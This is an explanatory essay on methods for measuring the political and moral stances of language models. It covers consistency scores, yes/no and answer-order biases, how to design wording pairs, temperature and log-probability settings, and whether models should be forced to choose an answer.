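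Politicians' answers are another way to measure how contested a question is. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), 192 elected Swiss candidates divided fairly evenly on most of the 67 Smartvote questions left after excluding the budget items. Their answers were lopsided on two questions, one about stay-at-home parenting and one about digitalisation, so those two were not contested, at least among politicians.

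The fourth measure is the margin of a real vote. A referendum margin covers only the people who turned out, but they were making a real decision, and Swiss results allow a comparison of close and decisive votes. A parliamentary margin is a much weaker measure of public disagreement, because a government with a majority of two seats will win nearly every vote narrowly, including votes on matters that most of the public agrees about.

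### Contested in one country and settled in another

The questions in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) cover issues on which a reasonable person could take either side and each option is normal somewhere. Germany and New Zealand have legalised and regulated sex work, while Sweden punishes the buyer. Germany has closed its nuclear power stations, France still relies on its own, and Japan has both a nuclear industry and a vocal movement against it. Law is only a rough guide to opinion, since people may go on arguing about a question after their country has settled it in law.

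Chen and colleagues tried to estimate how much such judgements differ. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro play ten people from different countries and judge whether each of 500 answers to questions on public issues expressed appropriate values. Every pair of characters agreed on less than 90 per cent of the answers. The German and Russian characters agreed on less than 70 per cent, as did the Arab and French ones. Because one model played all ten parts, the figures measure how the model portrays national differences and can't replace surveys in those countries.

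A grade therefore applies to an item in a particular country. This complicates a study in several languages, because the same language can be common in more than one country. A question in Spanish about abortion might come from someone in Spain, Mexico or Argentina, and the public may divide differently in each. The researcher can either name the country in the question or grade the item separately for each country where the language is common.

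Moore and colleagues named the country when they asked GPT-4 for topics. The controversial lists included gun control for the United States, the college entrance exam for China, refugee policy for Germany and hosting the Olympics for Japan. The uncontroversial lists included Thanksgiving, pandas, the Brandenburg Gate and sushi.

### What Moore, Deshpande and Yang did

Their 2024 study is still the main reference point for whether models answer less consistently on contested topics. It reports 8,000 questions on 300 topics, but it counts every translation as a new topic and every rewording as a new question. Without translations, there are 3,793 questions on 180 topics. These include about five wordings of each question, which leaves roughly 760 distinct questions, still a large set.

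The researchers asked these questions in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They tested GPT-4o and several open models, including Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. For most of the open models they also tested the base model, meaning the version before its developers tuned it into an assistant. They measured consistency in four ways:

- across rewordings of one question;
- across different questions on one topic;
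- between multiple-choice answers and longer written arguments;
- across translations.

They sent each prompt once, at temperature 0, and read off the probability that the model gave to each answer option. To compare these probabilities they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For distributions P and Q, with M as the average of the two:

JS = ½ × sum of P × ln(P ÷ M) + ½ × sum of Q × ln(Q ÷ M)

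Each sum runs over the answer options. Suppose a model supports a topic with probability 0.9 on one question and 0.6 on another. The average distribution is 0.75 for support and 0.25 for opposition. The first sum is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.75) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.25) = 0.072. The second is 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.75) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.25) = 0.054. The divergence is half their total, 0.063. Identical answers would give 0, and a switch from certain support to certain opposition would give ln 2, or 0.693.

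A topic has four or five questions, so the researchers first find a central distribution, the one with the smallest average divergence from all the answers. The inconsistency score is the average distance of the answers from that centre. If a model is certain of support on one question and certain of opposition on another, the centre is an even split. Each answer then has a divergence of 0.216 from the centre, and the square root of that is 0.46. Moore and colleagues give 0.46 as the maximum for two options, which requires taking the square root, although their printed formula has none.

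Across questions on the same controversial American topic, Llama 3 averaged 0.19, its base version 0.12, and the 84 people who took the same test 0.29, where lower scores mean more consistent answers. Another 81 people answered rewordings of single questions. On both tests, the large models were at least as consistent as the people. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, because they could only answer yes or no, so any change of answer counted as a complete reversal, while models could register a slight change in probability. The difference between models and people shrank under a cruder measure that compares only final answers.

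Models were less consistent on controversial topics in every country and language tested. By the topic measure, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, while GPT-4o was about 17 per cent more consistent. Tuned models also varied more from topic to topic than base models did. The tuned Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, whereas its base version scored about 0.2 and 0.1. People varied in much the same way as the tuned models, with scores from 0 to 0.44, but they answered only controversial American questions, so there is no human baseline for uncontroversial ones.

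Part of the difference between base and tuned models may come from the measure. A model that moves from 60 per cent support to 60 per cent opposition has changed its preferred answer but scores only 0.07, while one that moves from certain support to certain opposition scores 0.46. Tuning often makes a model's probabilities more extreme, so a base model may look steady only because its probabilities stay near 50 per cent.

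### Would a model that always says yes get the same result?

Some of the gap between settled and contested topics could also come from how GPT-4 worded the questions. On uncontroversial topics, "yes" nearly always meant support, so a model that answered yes to everything would look consistent. On controversial topics, "yes" meant opposition more often, so the same model would seem to contradict itself.

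The table shows how often "yes" meant support in each country's own language. The last two columns give an estimate of how many topics would have "yes" mean the same stance on every question if the reversed questions were distributed at random. A model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score on those topics.

| Topics from | "Yes" means support, controversial | "Yes" means support, uncontroversial | Perfect score for always yes, controversial | Perfect score for always yes, uncontroversial |
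|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 65% | 94% | 14% | 78% |
| Germany | 64% | 91% | 14% | 70% |
| China | 64% | 95% | 15% | 82% |
| Japan | 82% | 98% | 45% | 92% |

Another figure in the data looks wrong. For the American topics in Chinese translation, "yes" means support only 35 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for the same topics in English. The two add up to exactly 100, which suggests that someone reversed the labels, either in the table or in the data.

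The questions on individual topics show how always answering yes would affect the inconsistency score. The four on women's rights include whether women should receive equal pay for equal work and whether sexual harassment needs more attention. A yes to any of the four counts as support, so a model that always says yes has an inconsistency of 0, the same as Llama 3. Of the five questions on euthanasia, three ask whether it is acceptable or should be allowed. The other two ask whether people could misuse it and whether it could lead to a slippery slope. Five yeses therefore count as three votes for euthanasia and two against, for an inconsistency of 0.44. Llama 3 scored about 0.4.

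This doesn't prove that Llama 3 was answering yes out of habit. A thoughtful supporter of euthanasia could also answer yes five times, since one can want it legalised and still worry about abuse. The topic measure counts those answers as inconsistent, and this weakness in the measure remains even when a model has no habit of favouring one answer.

The results for sex education are also evidence against the always-yes explanation. It was among the four most consistent American topics, even though supporters of sex education would answer no to two of its four questions. One asks whether abstinence-only teaching is the best approach, and the other whether sex education leads to more sexual activity among teenagers. A model that always answered yes would score the maximum of 0.46 on this topic, so the models must mostly have been responding to the content of the questions.

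The measure based on rewordings avoids the problem. GPT-4 was instructed to reword each question without changing its answer, so someone who says yes to the original should say yes to every rewording. A model that always says yes scores 0 on both settled and contested items, so always saying yes can't create a gap between them. Moore and colleagues found the gap on this measure too, which is the better evidence for their conclusion.

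Poor rewordings don't explain it either. For the German, Chinese and Japanese questions, raters judged the different wordings to mean the same thing in about 70 per cent of controversial cases and 69 per cent of uncontroversial ones. Imperfect rewordings were therefore common, but about equally common in both groups.

Models probably answer less consistently on contested questions, though the size of the gap in the topic scores is doubtful. The data are public, so anyone could recalculate those scores with equal numbers of yes-supporting and no-supporting questions in each topic.

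### Polarised topics and newer models

Peng and colleagues tested 43 models released between April 2023 and September 2024 on more polarised and less polarised American topics, repeating each question ten times. On the more polarised topics, they scored answers from −1 (always Republican) to +1 (always Democratic) and reduced the score when the answers varied. Scores ranged from −0.39 to 1.00 and averaged 0.23, a mild Democratic lean. On most of the less polarised topics, they used five-point scales to measure things such as concern about climate change or accuracy about misinformation. The two sets of scores can't be used to tell which kind of topic produced steadier answers, because they measure different things.

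Their results do show why a battery shouldn't consist only of partisan questions. Models that leaned Republican tended to show less concern about global issues, but the two were only loosely related. Some models on each side of the centre were in a group with very high concern about discrimination, which their partisan scores alone would not have revealed.

Two studies fit the pattern that Moore and colleagues found. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), models wrote ten long arguments on each question, and the researchers inferred from each argument which values the model put first. The ranking was steadier on everyday moral dilemmas than on poll questions about subjects such as crime and politics. Tuned models were more consistent than base models, the opposite of the earlier result. The method may explain this, since base models are bad at writing focused arguments but can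 still give steady probabilities to two options. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) found that models' factual answers to people from different demographic groups varied more on topics such as border security and abortion access. However, consistency differed less between topics than between models, and factual answers are only indirect evidence about opinions.

Most work on the newest models covers only contested material. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores how evenly a model treats opposed political prompts in tone and helpfulness. GPT-5 averaged 64.7 per cent, GPT-5.2 43.0 and GPT-5.5 57.2, so newer versions are not reliably more even-handed. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 51.8. Gupta and colleagues give a model two prompts, one to explain why a view is right and one to defend the opposite view. On a scale from 0 to 100, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 66 for keeping to one position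 and GPT-5's chat version scored 19. Refusing both prompts counts as full consistency, but Opus refused only about 8 per cent of the time, so refusals can't explain most of its lead.

*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared the stances that models expressed under different prompting methods and found that, in most model families, the larger versions were not clearly more consistent. Some of the disagreement between methods arose because a model avoided taking a stance or responded to a side issue, which needn't mean that its opinion had changed. Nikolaev found that both large and small models were often incoherent on hard policy choices, even though they rarely declared themselves neutral. When they did take a position, different models tended to take the same one.

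Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of settled and contested topics on the leading models of late 2026. The older finding plausibly holds for them, but the gap between the two may well be narrower now, since GPT-4o, the only closed model Moore and colleagues tested, had the smallest gap in their study.

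## Separating a model's view from its habit of saying yes or no

A model's "Yes" to "Should the country close its nuclear power stations?" may reflect an opinion, a habit of saying yes, or a preference for the first option, since "Answer yes or no" puts yes first. Repeating the same question can't separate these causes, so a researcher has to change the wording and the order of the options and check whether the answer changes.

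### Answering no to both versions

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic moral dilemmas. In the first study, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 recommended doing nothing more often than a sample of 285 Americans did. But when a question asks whether to act, "no" also means doing nothing, so a preference for inaction produces the same answers as a preference for the word "no".

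A second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas to separate a preference for inaction from a habit of saying no. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on it rather than help. Someone who prefers inaction says no to the first and yes to the second. A model that says no to both gives opposite advice depending on the wording. Most of the models had this bias, but people did not.

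The third study, with 491 people, used dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models, according to 404 Media. The preference for inaction also remained, so the models had two separate biases.

In the last study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the cause of the two biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot, and a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). Only the chatbot had the biases. The researchers concluded that the biases probably come from the training that turns a model into an assistant. This is good evidence for Llama, but Llama is one family of models, and some newer assistants lean towards yes.

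### Two wordings, two numbers

The remedy is to ask each item as a wording pair and calculate the view and the habit separately. Take closing the power stations as the opinion to score. Let p+ be the share of answers that endorse closing them when "yes" means close, and p− the share that endorse it when "no" means close. Then:

view: z = p+ + p− − 1

habit: b = p+ − p−

Both run from −1 to +1. A positive view favours closing the stations, and a positive habit favours "yes".

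Suppose a model endorses closing them in 80 per cent of its answers to the wording where yes means closing them, and in 40 per cent of its answers to the wording where no does. Its view is then 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, and its habit of saying yes, b, is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. A study with only the first wording would have reported a bias score of 0.6, two thirds of it due to habit. The share of yeses over both wordings is (1 + b) ÷ 2, here 70 per cent.

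Hirose and Uchida reported scores for their 103 split questions that amount to z, but they didn't report b. Reporting both is useful because a strong habit limits how large the measured view can be, even when the two wordings are averaged. Since p+ and p− must lie between 0 and 1, the sizes of z and b can't add up to more than 1. If a model says no 95 per cent of the time, its habit is −0.9 and its measured view will be between −0.1 and 0.1, even if it would argue strongly for one side in an essay.

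The formulas can also change how one reads a published result. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models about legal texts in English, German and Polish. One version of each question offered two neutral options, such as "Valid" and "Void" for a contract clause. Other versions asked either whether the model agreed that the clause was valid or whether it disagreed. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, but concluded that the models lean towards "no" in English, whatever that answer means.

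The English counts don't support this. For the "disagree" version, Braun compared the number of "No" answers with the number of "Void" answers to the neutral question. But a model that judges a clause valid should answer "No" when asked whether it disagrees, so the comparison should be with the "Valid" answers. All five models answered "No" less often than they answered "Valid". If one treats "agree" and "disagree" as a wording pair, the habit is +0.26 for Llama 3.1 8B, +0.20 for Mistral Small, +0.28 for Gemma 2, +0.30 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.02 for GPT-4o, so four of the five leaned towards "Yes". That lean may be due to the order of the options rather than the word itself, because Braun's example prompts all put "Yes" before "No".

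### Splitting the habit into word and position

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied both the answer word and its position to separate their effects. The data cover 1.35 million requests sent to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models between June and August 2026. Most of the models ran at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations.

The questions concern twenty moral dilemmas, nearly all taken word for word from the materials of Cheung and colleagues. Each sets a course that follows a moral rule against one that weighs costs and benefits, in situations such as assisted suicide or an overloaded lifeboat. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about vets, so the main results cover 18. The two wordings in a pair differ by a single word, "approve" or "oppose", and each comes with the options in both orders, "yes or no" and "no or yes". The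 four combinations give two habits, one for each order:

habit with yes first = word + position

habit with no first = word − position

The word effect is therefore half the sum of the two habits, and the position effect is half their difference. A negative word effect means the model leans towards "no", and a negative position effect means it leans towards the option printed last.

With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a habit of −0.91 when the options were in the usual order, "yes or no", meaning that about 95 per cent of its answers were no. Of this, −0.70 came from favouring the word "no" and −0.21 from favouring the last option. With "no or yes", the two effects partly cancelled, and the habit was about −0.48. Two teams using different orders would therefore have reached very different results for the same model. These figures are less certain than most, because Sonnet 4.5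 gave usable answers to all four combinations in only 43 per cent of the planned sets.

The table shows one setting for each of eight models. The last column comes from a separate test that used the letters A and B instead of yes and no.

| Model and reasoning setting | Habit, yes first | Word | Position | Preference for affirming (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | 0.04 |
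| Claude Haiku 4.5, off | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5, off | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, off | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, none | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | −0.02 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

No single correction would work for all of these models. Subtracting a standard "no" bias would make Sonnet 4.5's scores more accurate but introduce an error into GPT-5.5's.

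### A preference for affirming

In a yes-or-no prompt, the word "yes" always affirms what the question asks. The word effect therefore combines a model's tendency to favor the word itself with its tendency to agree, and the two could cancel out if they work in opposite directions. Reversing the question can't separate them, because "yes" also affirms the reversed question.

Huang isolated the model's preference for affirming by telling it to answer with a letter. In some prompts A stood for yes and B for no, and in others the meanings were swapped. With the two wordings and two orders, this makes eight prompts per dilemma. Averaging over all eight cancels any preference for a letter, a position or a side of the dilemma, leaving only the preference for affirming.

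GPT-5.6 Luna with no reasoning appeared to have almost no bias towards yes or no in the yes-or-no format (−0.08). When it answered with letters instead, its preference for affirming was +0.42 (95 per cent interval 0.27 to 0.58), so about 71 per cent of its answers affirmed the question, regardless of the question's direction. The result was similar with the digits 1 and 2 (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39).

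It is less clear why the preference doesn't show up with yes and no. Perhaps Luna tends to affirm but also tends to avoid the word "yes", and the two tendencies cancel, though this doesn't fit well with Luna's preference for the label "I do" over "I do not".

The size of the effect also depends on how the question is reversed. Huang repeated the test with three configurations, rewriting the whole question to ask about the opposite course of action instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose". Luna's preference for affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.13, and the interval for the new figure included zero. Its word effect in the yes-or-no format strengthened from −0.03 to −0.29, and Claude Haiku 4.5's habit strengthened from −0.74 to −0.94. Political wording pairs are usually made by rewriting the whole question, as in "close" and "keep open", so these later figures are probably the better guide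 for political studies.

Switching to letters therefore doesn't replace asking each question with reversed wording as well. A study that asked Luna each question once, with A for yes and B for no, would have added a false lean of up to 0.42 towards whatever the questions proposed. Letters can also introduce new preferences. Claude Opus 5 without reasoning favoured one letter over the other by 0.32. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral choices, and they argue that earlier conclusions about those choices no longer hold.

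The formula can mistake a neutral opinion for a habit of saying no, because someone who neither approves nor opposes would answer no to both questions. For Sonnet 4.5, the results with letters are fairly good evidence against this explanation. A neutral respondent should also choose whichever letter means no, both times, and get a strongly negative score for affirming. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.04, although only 11 of the 18 dilemmas had enough usable answers for this test. With digits, which covered all 18, it scored −0.13, still far from −0.70. Most of its noes therefore seem to have come from the word "no" itself rather than from a neutral opinion.

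### Why a habit disappears on easy questions

The question also affects whether a habit of saying yes or no shows up. Someone who is certain that torture is wrong will say so however the question is worded, and models behave in much the same way.

To show this, Huang needed a measure of each model's view that didn't involve yes or no. Huang had the models rate how acceptable, right or advisable each course of action was on four numerical scales, and varied the wording and the direction of the scale. The average difference between the ratings of the two courses, θ, runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means the model rates them equally.

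Huang then fitted a curve with two parameters to each model's answers. One parameter, m, is how far the answer format shifts the model, in the same units as θ. The other, s, describes how quickly the model becomes certain as θ moves away from 0, with a small s meaning that even a slight preference settles the answer. In the notation used above:

p+ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ + m) ÷ s))

p− = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − m) ÷ s))

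When m = 0.2 and s = 0.2, a dilemma with θ = 0 gives p+ = 0.73 and p− = 0.27, so the measured habit is 0.46. A dilemma with θ = 0.8 gives p+ = 0.99 and p− = 0.95, so the measured habit is 0.04. The model is equally susceptible in both cases, but a set of lopsided questions like the second would make it look almost unbiased.

The fits therefore suggest different explanations for a habit near zero in different models. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning rated the two courses nearly equally in 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a habit could easily have affected its answers, but m was only −0.03. This is the study's best evidence of robustness, although the interval (−0.12 to 0.09) is also consistent with a moderate effect, and the same model had a preference for affirming of 0.22 when it answered with letters. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. Its fit shows a pull towards the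 word "no" and a smaller pull towards the first option, but neither showed much in its answers because it had firm views on nearly all the dilemmas. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive (s = 0.03) that the data can't show how susceptible it is.

Huang also tested the fit on ten new dilemmas, using the parameters from the original ones to predict Claude Haiku 4.5's responses before decoding its yes-or-no answers.

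| Effect | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Word | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Position | −0.37 | −0.32 |

The averages were close, but predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for the position. For the position effect, assuming the same average as before would have been more accurate than using the fit. The curve explains the general pattern but is too inaccurate to correct the score of a single item.

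Studies that use a set of political questions should report how many of them each model is nearly undecided on, since a habit of saying yes or no can distort those answers the most.

### What reasoning changed

Reasoning before answering reduced the largest habits but did not fully remove them. The habit shrank from −0.74 to −0.42 in Claude Haiku 4.5, from −0.91 to −0.22 in Sonnet 4.5 and from −0.32 to −0.04 in Opus 5.

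In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the position effect (from −0.13 to −0.02) but barely changed the word effect. GPT-5.4 mini's yes-or-no habit rose from 0.01 without reasoning to 0.19 at low effort, then fell to 0.11 at high effort. Luna's habit hardly changed (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), but its preference for affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then 0.22, an improvement that a researcher tracking only the yes-or-no habit would have missed.

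Models don't always reason when asked to. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens on 96.5 per cent of requests and Sonnet 5 on 99.1 per cent. When Huang gave Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven. A study that compares "reasoning" with "no reasoning" should report how many reasoning tokens the model used, because the two conditions may be practically identical.

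### Answers in the model's own words

Another way to avoid a preference for "yes" or "A" is to use open-ended questions. Huang also had the models state in their own words what they would do, and a separate model recorded the choice made in each reply.

When models could write freely, 97.5 per cent of the 23,035 replies committed to one course of action, although models are often thought to hedge in such replies. The prompts may explain much of this. One of the twelve began "You must decide" and asked for a single course of action, which rules out a yes-or-no answer but still makes the model choose, so the figure doesn't show that models volunteer opinions.

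The recording step appears reliable. One Claude model and one GPT model classified the replies separately and agreed on 99.3 per cent of those that both scored. Every disagreement was about whether the reply contained a choice at all. Swapping the order of the options shown to the classifier changed none of the 2,257 verdicts compared. Huang also checked 120 difficult replies without seeing the classifiers' verdicts, and nearly all the disagreements were again about whether a reply contained a choice.

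The views recorded this way closely matched the numerical ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87 across the 21 configurations included. Yes-or-no answers correlated equally well with the ratings once Huang combined both wordings and both orders, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep the cheaper yes-or-no format. But a correlation only shows that the methods rank the dilemmas similarly. Even with a correlation of 0.87, a model could come out more favourable to every course of action under one method than under the other.

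Real differences between models remain after correcting for their habits of saying yes or no. For example, in a dilemma based on events in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash rated the sacrificial option at +0.99, while the panel averaged −0.67. Gemini also chose that option in free text and gave reasons for it, so the yes-or-no format can't explain its disagreement with the other models.

### From moral dilemmas to political questions

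The studies by Huang and by Cheung and colleagues both used moral dilemmas. Applying their results to questions about taxes or immigration is an inference, but a reasonable one, because the habits of saying yes or no concern the form of the answer and also appear on quite different subjects.

The best evidence comes from questions with a right answer, because a model's habit of saying yes or no can't be mistaken for its opinion. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 short problems. In one, the model is told that Savir is probably going to be at a party and is asked whether Savir might be there. A model that always says yes gets every "yes" problem right and every "no" problem wrong, so they scored each model on whichever kind it did worse at. Only nine of the 29 beat chance. Most had a fixed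 preference, some for yes and some for no.

Neither the size nor the direction of a model's habit of saying yes or no necessarily carries over to political questions. Developers train assistants specifically to handle political subjects with care, which might strengthen a habit of saying no or replace it with refusals. It is safest to measure the habit on the political questions themselves, separately for each model and language.

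### The smallest set of prompts

For a yes-or-no study, four versions of each item are enough to separate the view, the word and the position:

| Version | Question | Instruction | Answer in favour of closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Should the country close its nuclear power stations? | Answer only yes or no. | Yes |
| 2 | Should the country close its nuclear power stations? | Answer only no or yes. | Yes |
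| 3 | Should the country keep its nuclear power stations open? | Answer only yes or no. | No |
| 4 | Should the country keep its nuclear power stations open? | Answer only no or yes. | No |

Let a, b, c and d be the average answers to versions 1 to 4, with yes as +1 and no as −1 throughout. Then:

view = (a + b − c − d) ÷ 4

word = (a + b + c + d) ÷ 4

position = (a − b + c − d) ÷ 4

If the averages are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, the view is 0.2, the word effect is 0.4 and the position effect is 0.2. Version 1 alone would suggest strong support for closing the stations.

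If the budget allows only two versions, they should be 1 and 3, which keep the options in the same order. In the example, half the difference between them is 0.2, the correct view. Using 1 and 4, which reverses everything at once, gives 0.4. The option in favour of closing comes first in both, so the position effect is counted as part of the view.

A study should also include the eight-prompt letter test on a sample of items, since the four versions can't reveal a preference for affirming. With 400 items and five repeats, the four versions take 8,000 requests per model and language, and a letter test on 40 items adds 1,600. If that is too many, cutting repeats is better than cutting versions, because in Huang's numerical ratings about 90 per cent of the variation between versions came from the wording and format, and about 10 per cent from chance.

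Finally, researchers should send the requests for all versions in random order over the same days. Huang compared Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026 under the same model name and found that a measure of its position effect had roughly halved, from −0.18 to −0.09, while its overall habit stayed at −0.27. A team that had collected the "yes or no" versions in June and the "no or yes" versions in August could have mistaken a change in the model for an effect of the order of the options.

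## Collecting answers: repeats, refusals and the option not to choose

After preparing every version of each item, the researcher has to decide how to send the questions, how often to repeat them, and how to handle replies that are neither yes nor no. In one Swiss case, the handling of those replies alone turned a large majority for yes into an even split.

### Settings for each request

Separate requests, sent in random order, are easy to defend. The choice of temperature is more disputed.

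Repeating a question at temperature 0 adds almost no information. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, gave 20 models 225 short scenarios about cultural values, each with two options, and asked each question at least 30 times at temperature 0. The typical model gave the same answer about 99.5 per cent of the time. To work out how much the repeats were worth, they used a formula from survey sampling:

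design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here n is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between repeats of the same question. With 30 repeats and the median correlation of 0.985, the design effect is 29.6, so 6,750 replies carry as much information as about 228 independent ones. Treating them as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

At higher temperatures, repeats show how close a model is to undecided. Suppose a model's probability of saying yes is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items. With K repeats at temperature 1, the variance of the items' yes shares is:

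variance = 1/12 + 1 ÷ (6K)

The variance is 0.25 with one repeat and 0.12 with five. At temperature 0 a model gives the same answer to an item every time, so the variance stays at 0.25 regardless of the number of repeats. Didenko and colleagues cite a similar calculation by Miller, who warns against testing at temperature 0. But when they reran 11 models at the temperatures the vendors recommend, no model's score changed significantly and the rankings were nearly identical, which suggests that temperature matters little for ranking models. The main reason to use a higher temperature is that it gives more informative scores for individual items.

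Some providers no longer let researchers set the temperature for certain models, and researchers may not notice. Anthropic returns an error when a request sets the temperature for Claude Opus 4.7, but OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the setting. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behaviour for Sonnet 5. A researcher who requests temperature 0 through OpenRouter therefore gets the default and may report a setting that never applied. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter also ignored one of the settings for how much Claude 4.6 and newer models should reason. Researchers should record the settings they requested, along with the model version and number of reasoning tokens returned with each reply.

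Models with different names may be the same model. In the study by Didenko and colleagues, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT had identical results on all 214 scenarios with usable answers, so the study effectively tested 19 models, not 20.

Changing the reasoning setting can also change a model's answers. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning off (or at its minimum) and then on, taking the majority of three answers in each setting. The verdict changed on 1 per cent of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 per cent for Qwen3.5. These figures don't rank the models fairly, because Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens and Qwen used 2,639. Without reasoning, all five models agreed on 79 of the scenarios, so a set of more contested questions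 might show more changes.

Reasoning can also strengthen a model's bias. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) measured gender stereotypes on a scale from −1 to +1. On one test that made models choose between two options, telling Llama 3.1 70B to reason step by step raised its score from 0.22 to 0.75. The instruction usually had little effect on yes-or-no questions about one group at a time, which is somewhat reassuring for yes-or-no studies.

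### Reading the text or the probabilities

A researcher can read the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as its first token instead of sampling answers. One request then gives the probabilities that repeated sampling can only estimate. If the probability of yes is 0.75, the bias score is 0.5, but a score from ten sampled answers would have a standard error of 0.27.

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) describes a common procedure. The researcher requests the 20 likeliest first tokens, keeps those that are answer options, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Rescaling can hide a refusal. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.45, "No" has 0.15, and "As", the start of "As an AI, I don't have opinions", has 0.40. After rescaling, "Yes" has 0.75 and "No" has 0.25, and the result no longer shows the 40 per cent chance of a non-answer.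 If no option has a usable probability, the procedure assigns equal probabilities to all of them. In a yes-or-no study, a model that was certain to refuse would then appear evenly balanced between yes and no.

*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the valid answers among the top five tokens and flags any case where the total is below 0.90. The total in the example is 0.60, so the researcher would know not to trust the score.

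Some models don't provide usable probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that GPT-4o supplied probabilities but Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and two reasoning models did not. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that when a model reasons before it answers, its first token isn't the answer. Probabilities can also vary between identical requests. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT assigned a probability of 90 per cent to a grade for a piece of research in one run and 82 per cent to the same grade in another.

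A study that compares models from several companies will usually have to rely on sampled text. Probabilities are still an easy check where they are available.

### Should a model have to choose?

Röttger and colleagues object to forcing models to choose because the models they tested in January 2024 often made no choice unless forced. They gave ten models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test with the answer options but no instruction to pick one. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the fourth GPT model gave one. The Llama 2 models gave valid answers to between 6.5 and 45.2 per cent of the statements, depending on their size. The two Mistral models gave the most, at 71.0 and 75.8 per cent.

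They then added four increasingly forceful instructions, ranging from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. One Mistral model gave a valid answer every time under all four, while the GPT-4 models almost never did. Llama 2 followed the plain instructions but stopped giving valid answers when the prompt contained threats. If a study reports only valid answers, its sample may therefore depend partly on the exact wording of the instruction.

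In a sample of 100 invalid replies from the unforced test, only six were outright refusals. Although 95 stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion, 63 went on to argue both sides and 22 argued for one side. Counting all 100 as refusals would hide the 22 one-sided replies.

Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only under pressure, that side is a poor basis for conclusions about the model. They also found that forced choices often conflicted with longer written answers, even when the writing prompt demanded a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in writing, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. This suggests that a tendency to agree in the multiple-choice format, or to disagree in writing, explains part of the conflict.

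*The Neutral Mask* (2026) goes further, suggesting that the left lean in earlier studies may result from forcing models to choose an answer. The model it examined wrote balanced replies to all 84 prompts. A compass test can't distinguish a model with liberal views from one whose default answers happen to match liberal positions.

However, users also demand one-word answers. Someone who asks how to vote on a ballot measure and wants only a yes or no will get the forced answer, whatever the model would have written with more room. If those answers lean one way across millions of users, the lean matters even if it doesn't reflect a stable opinion.

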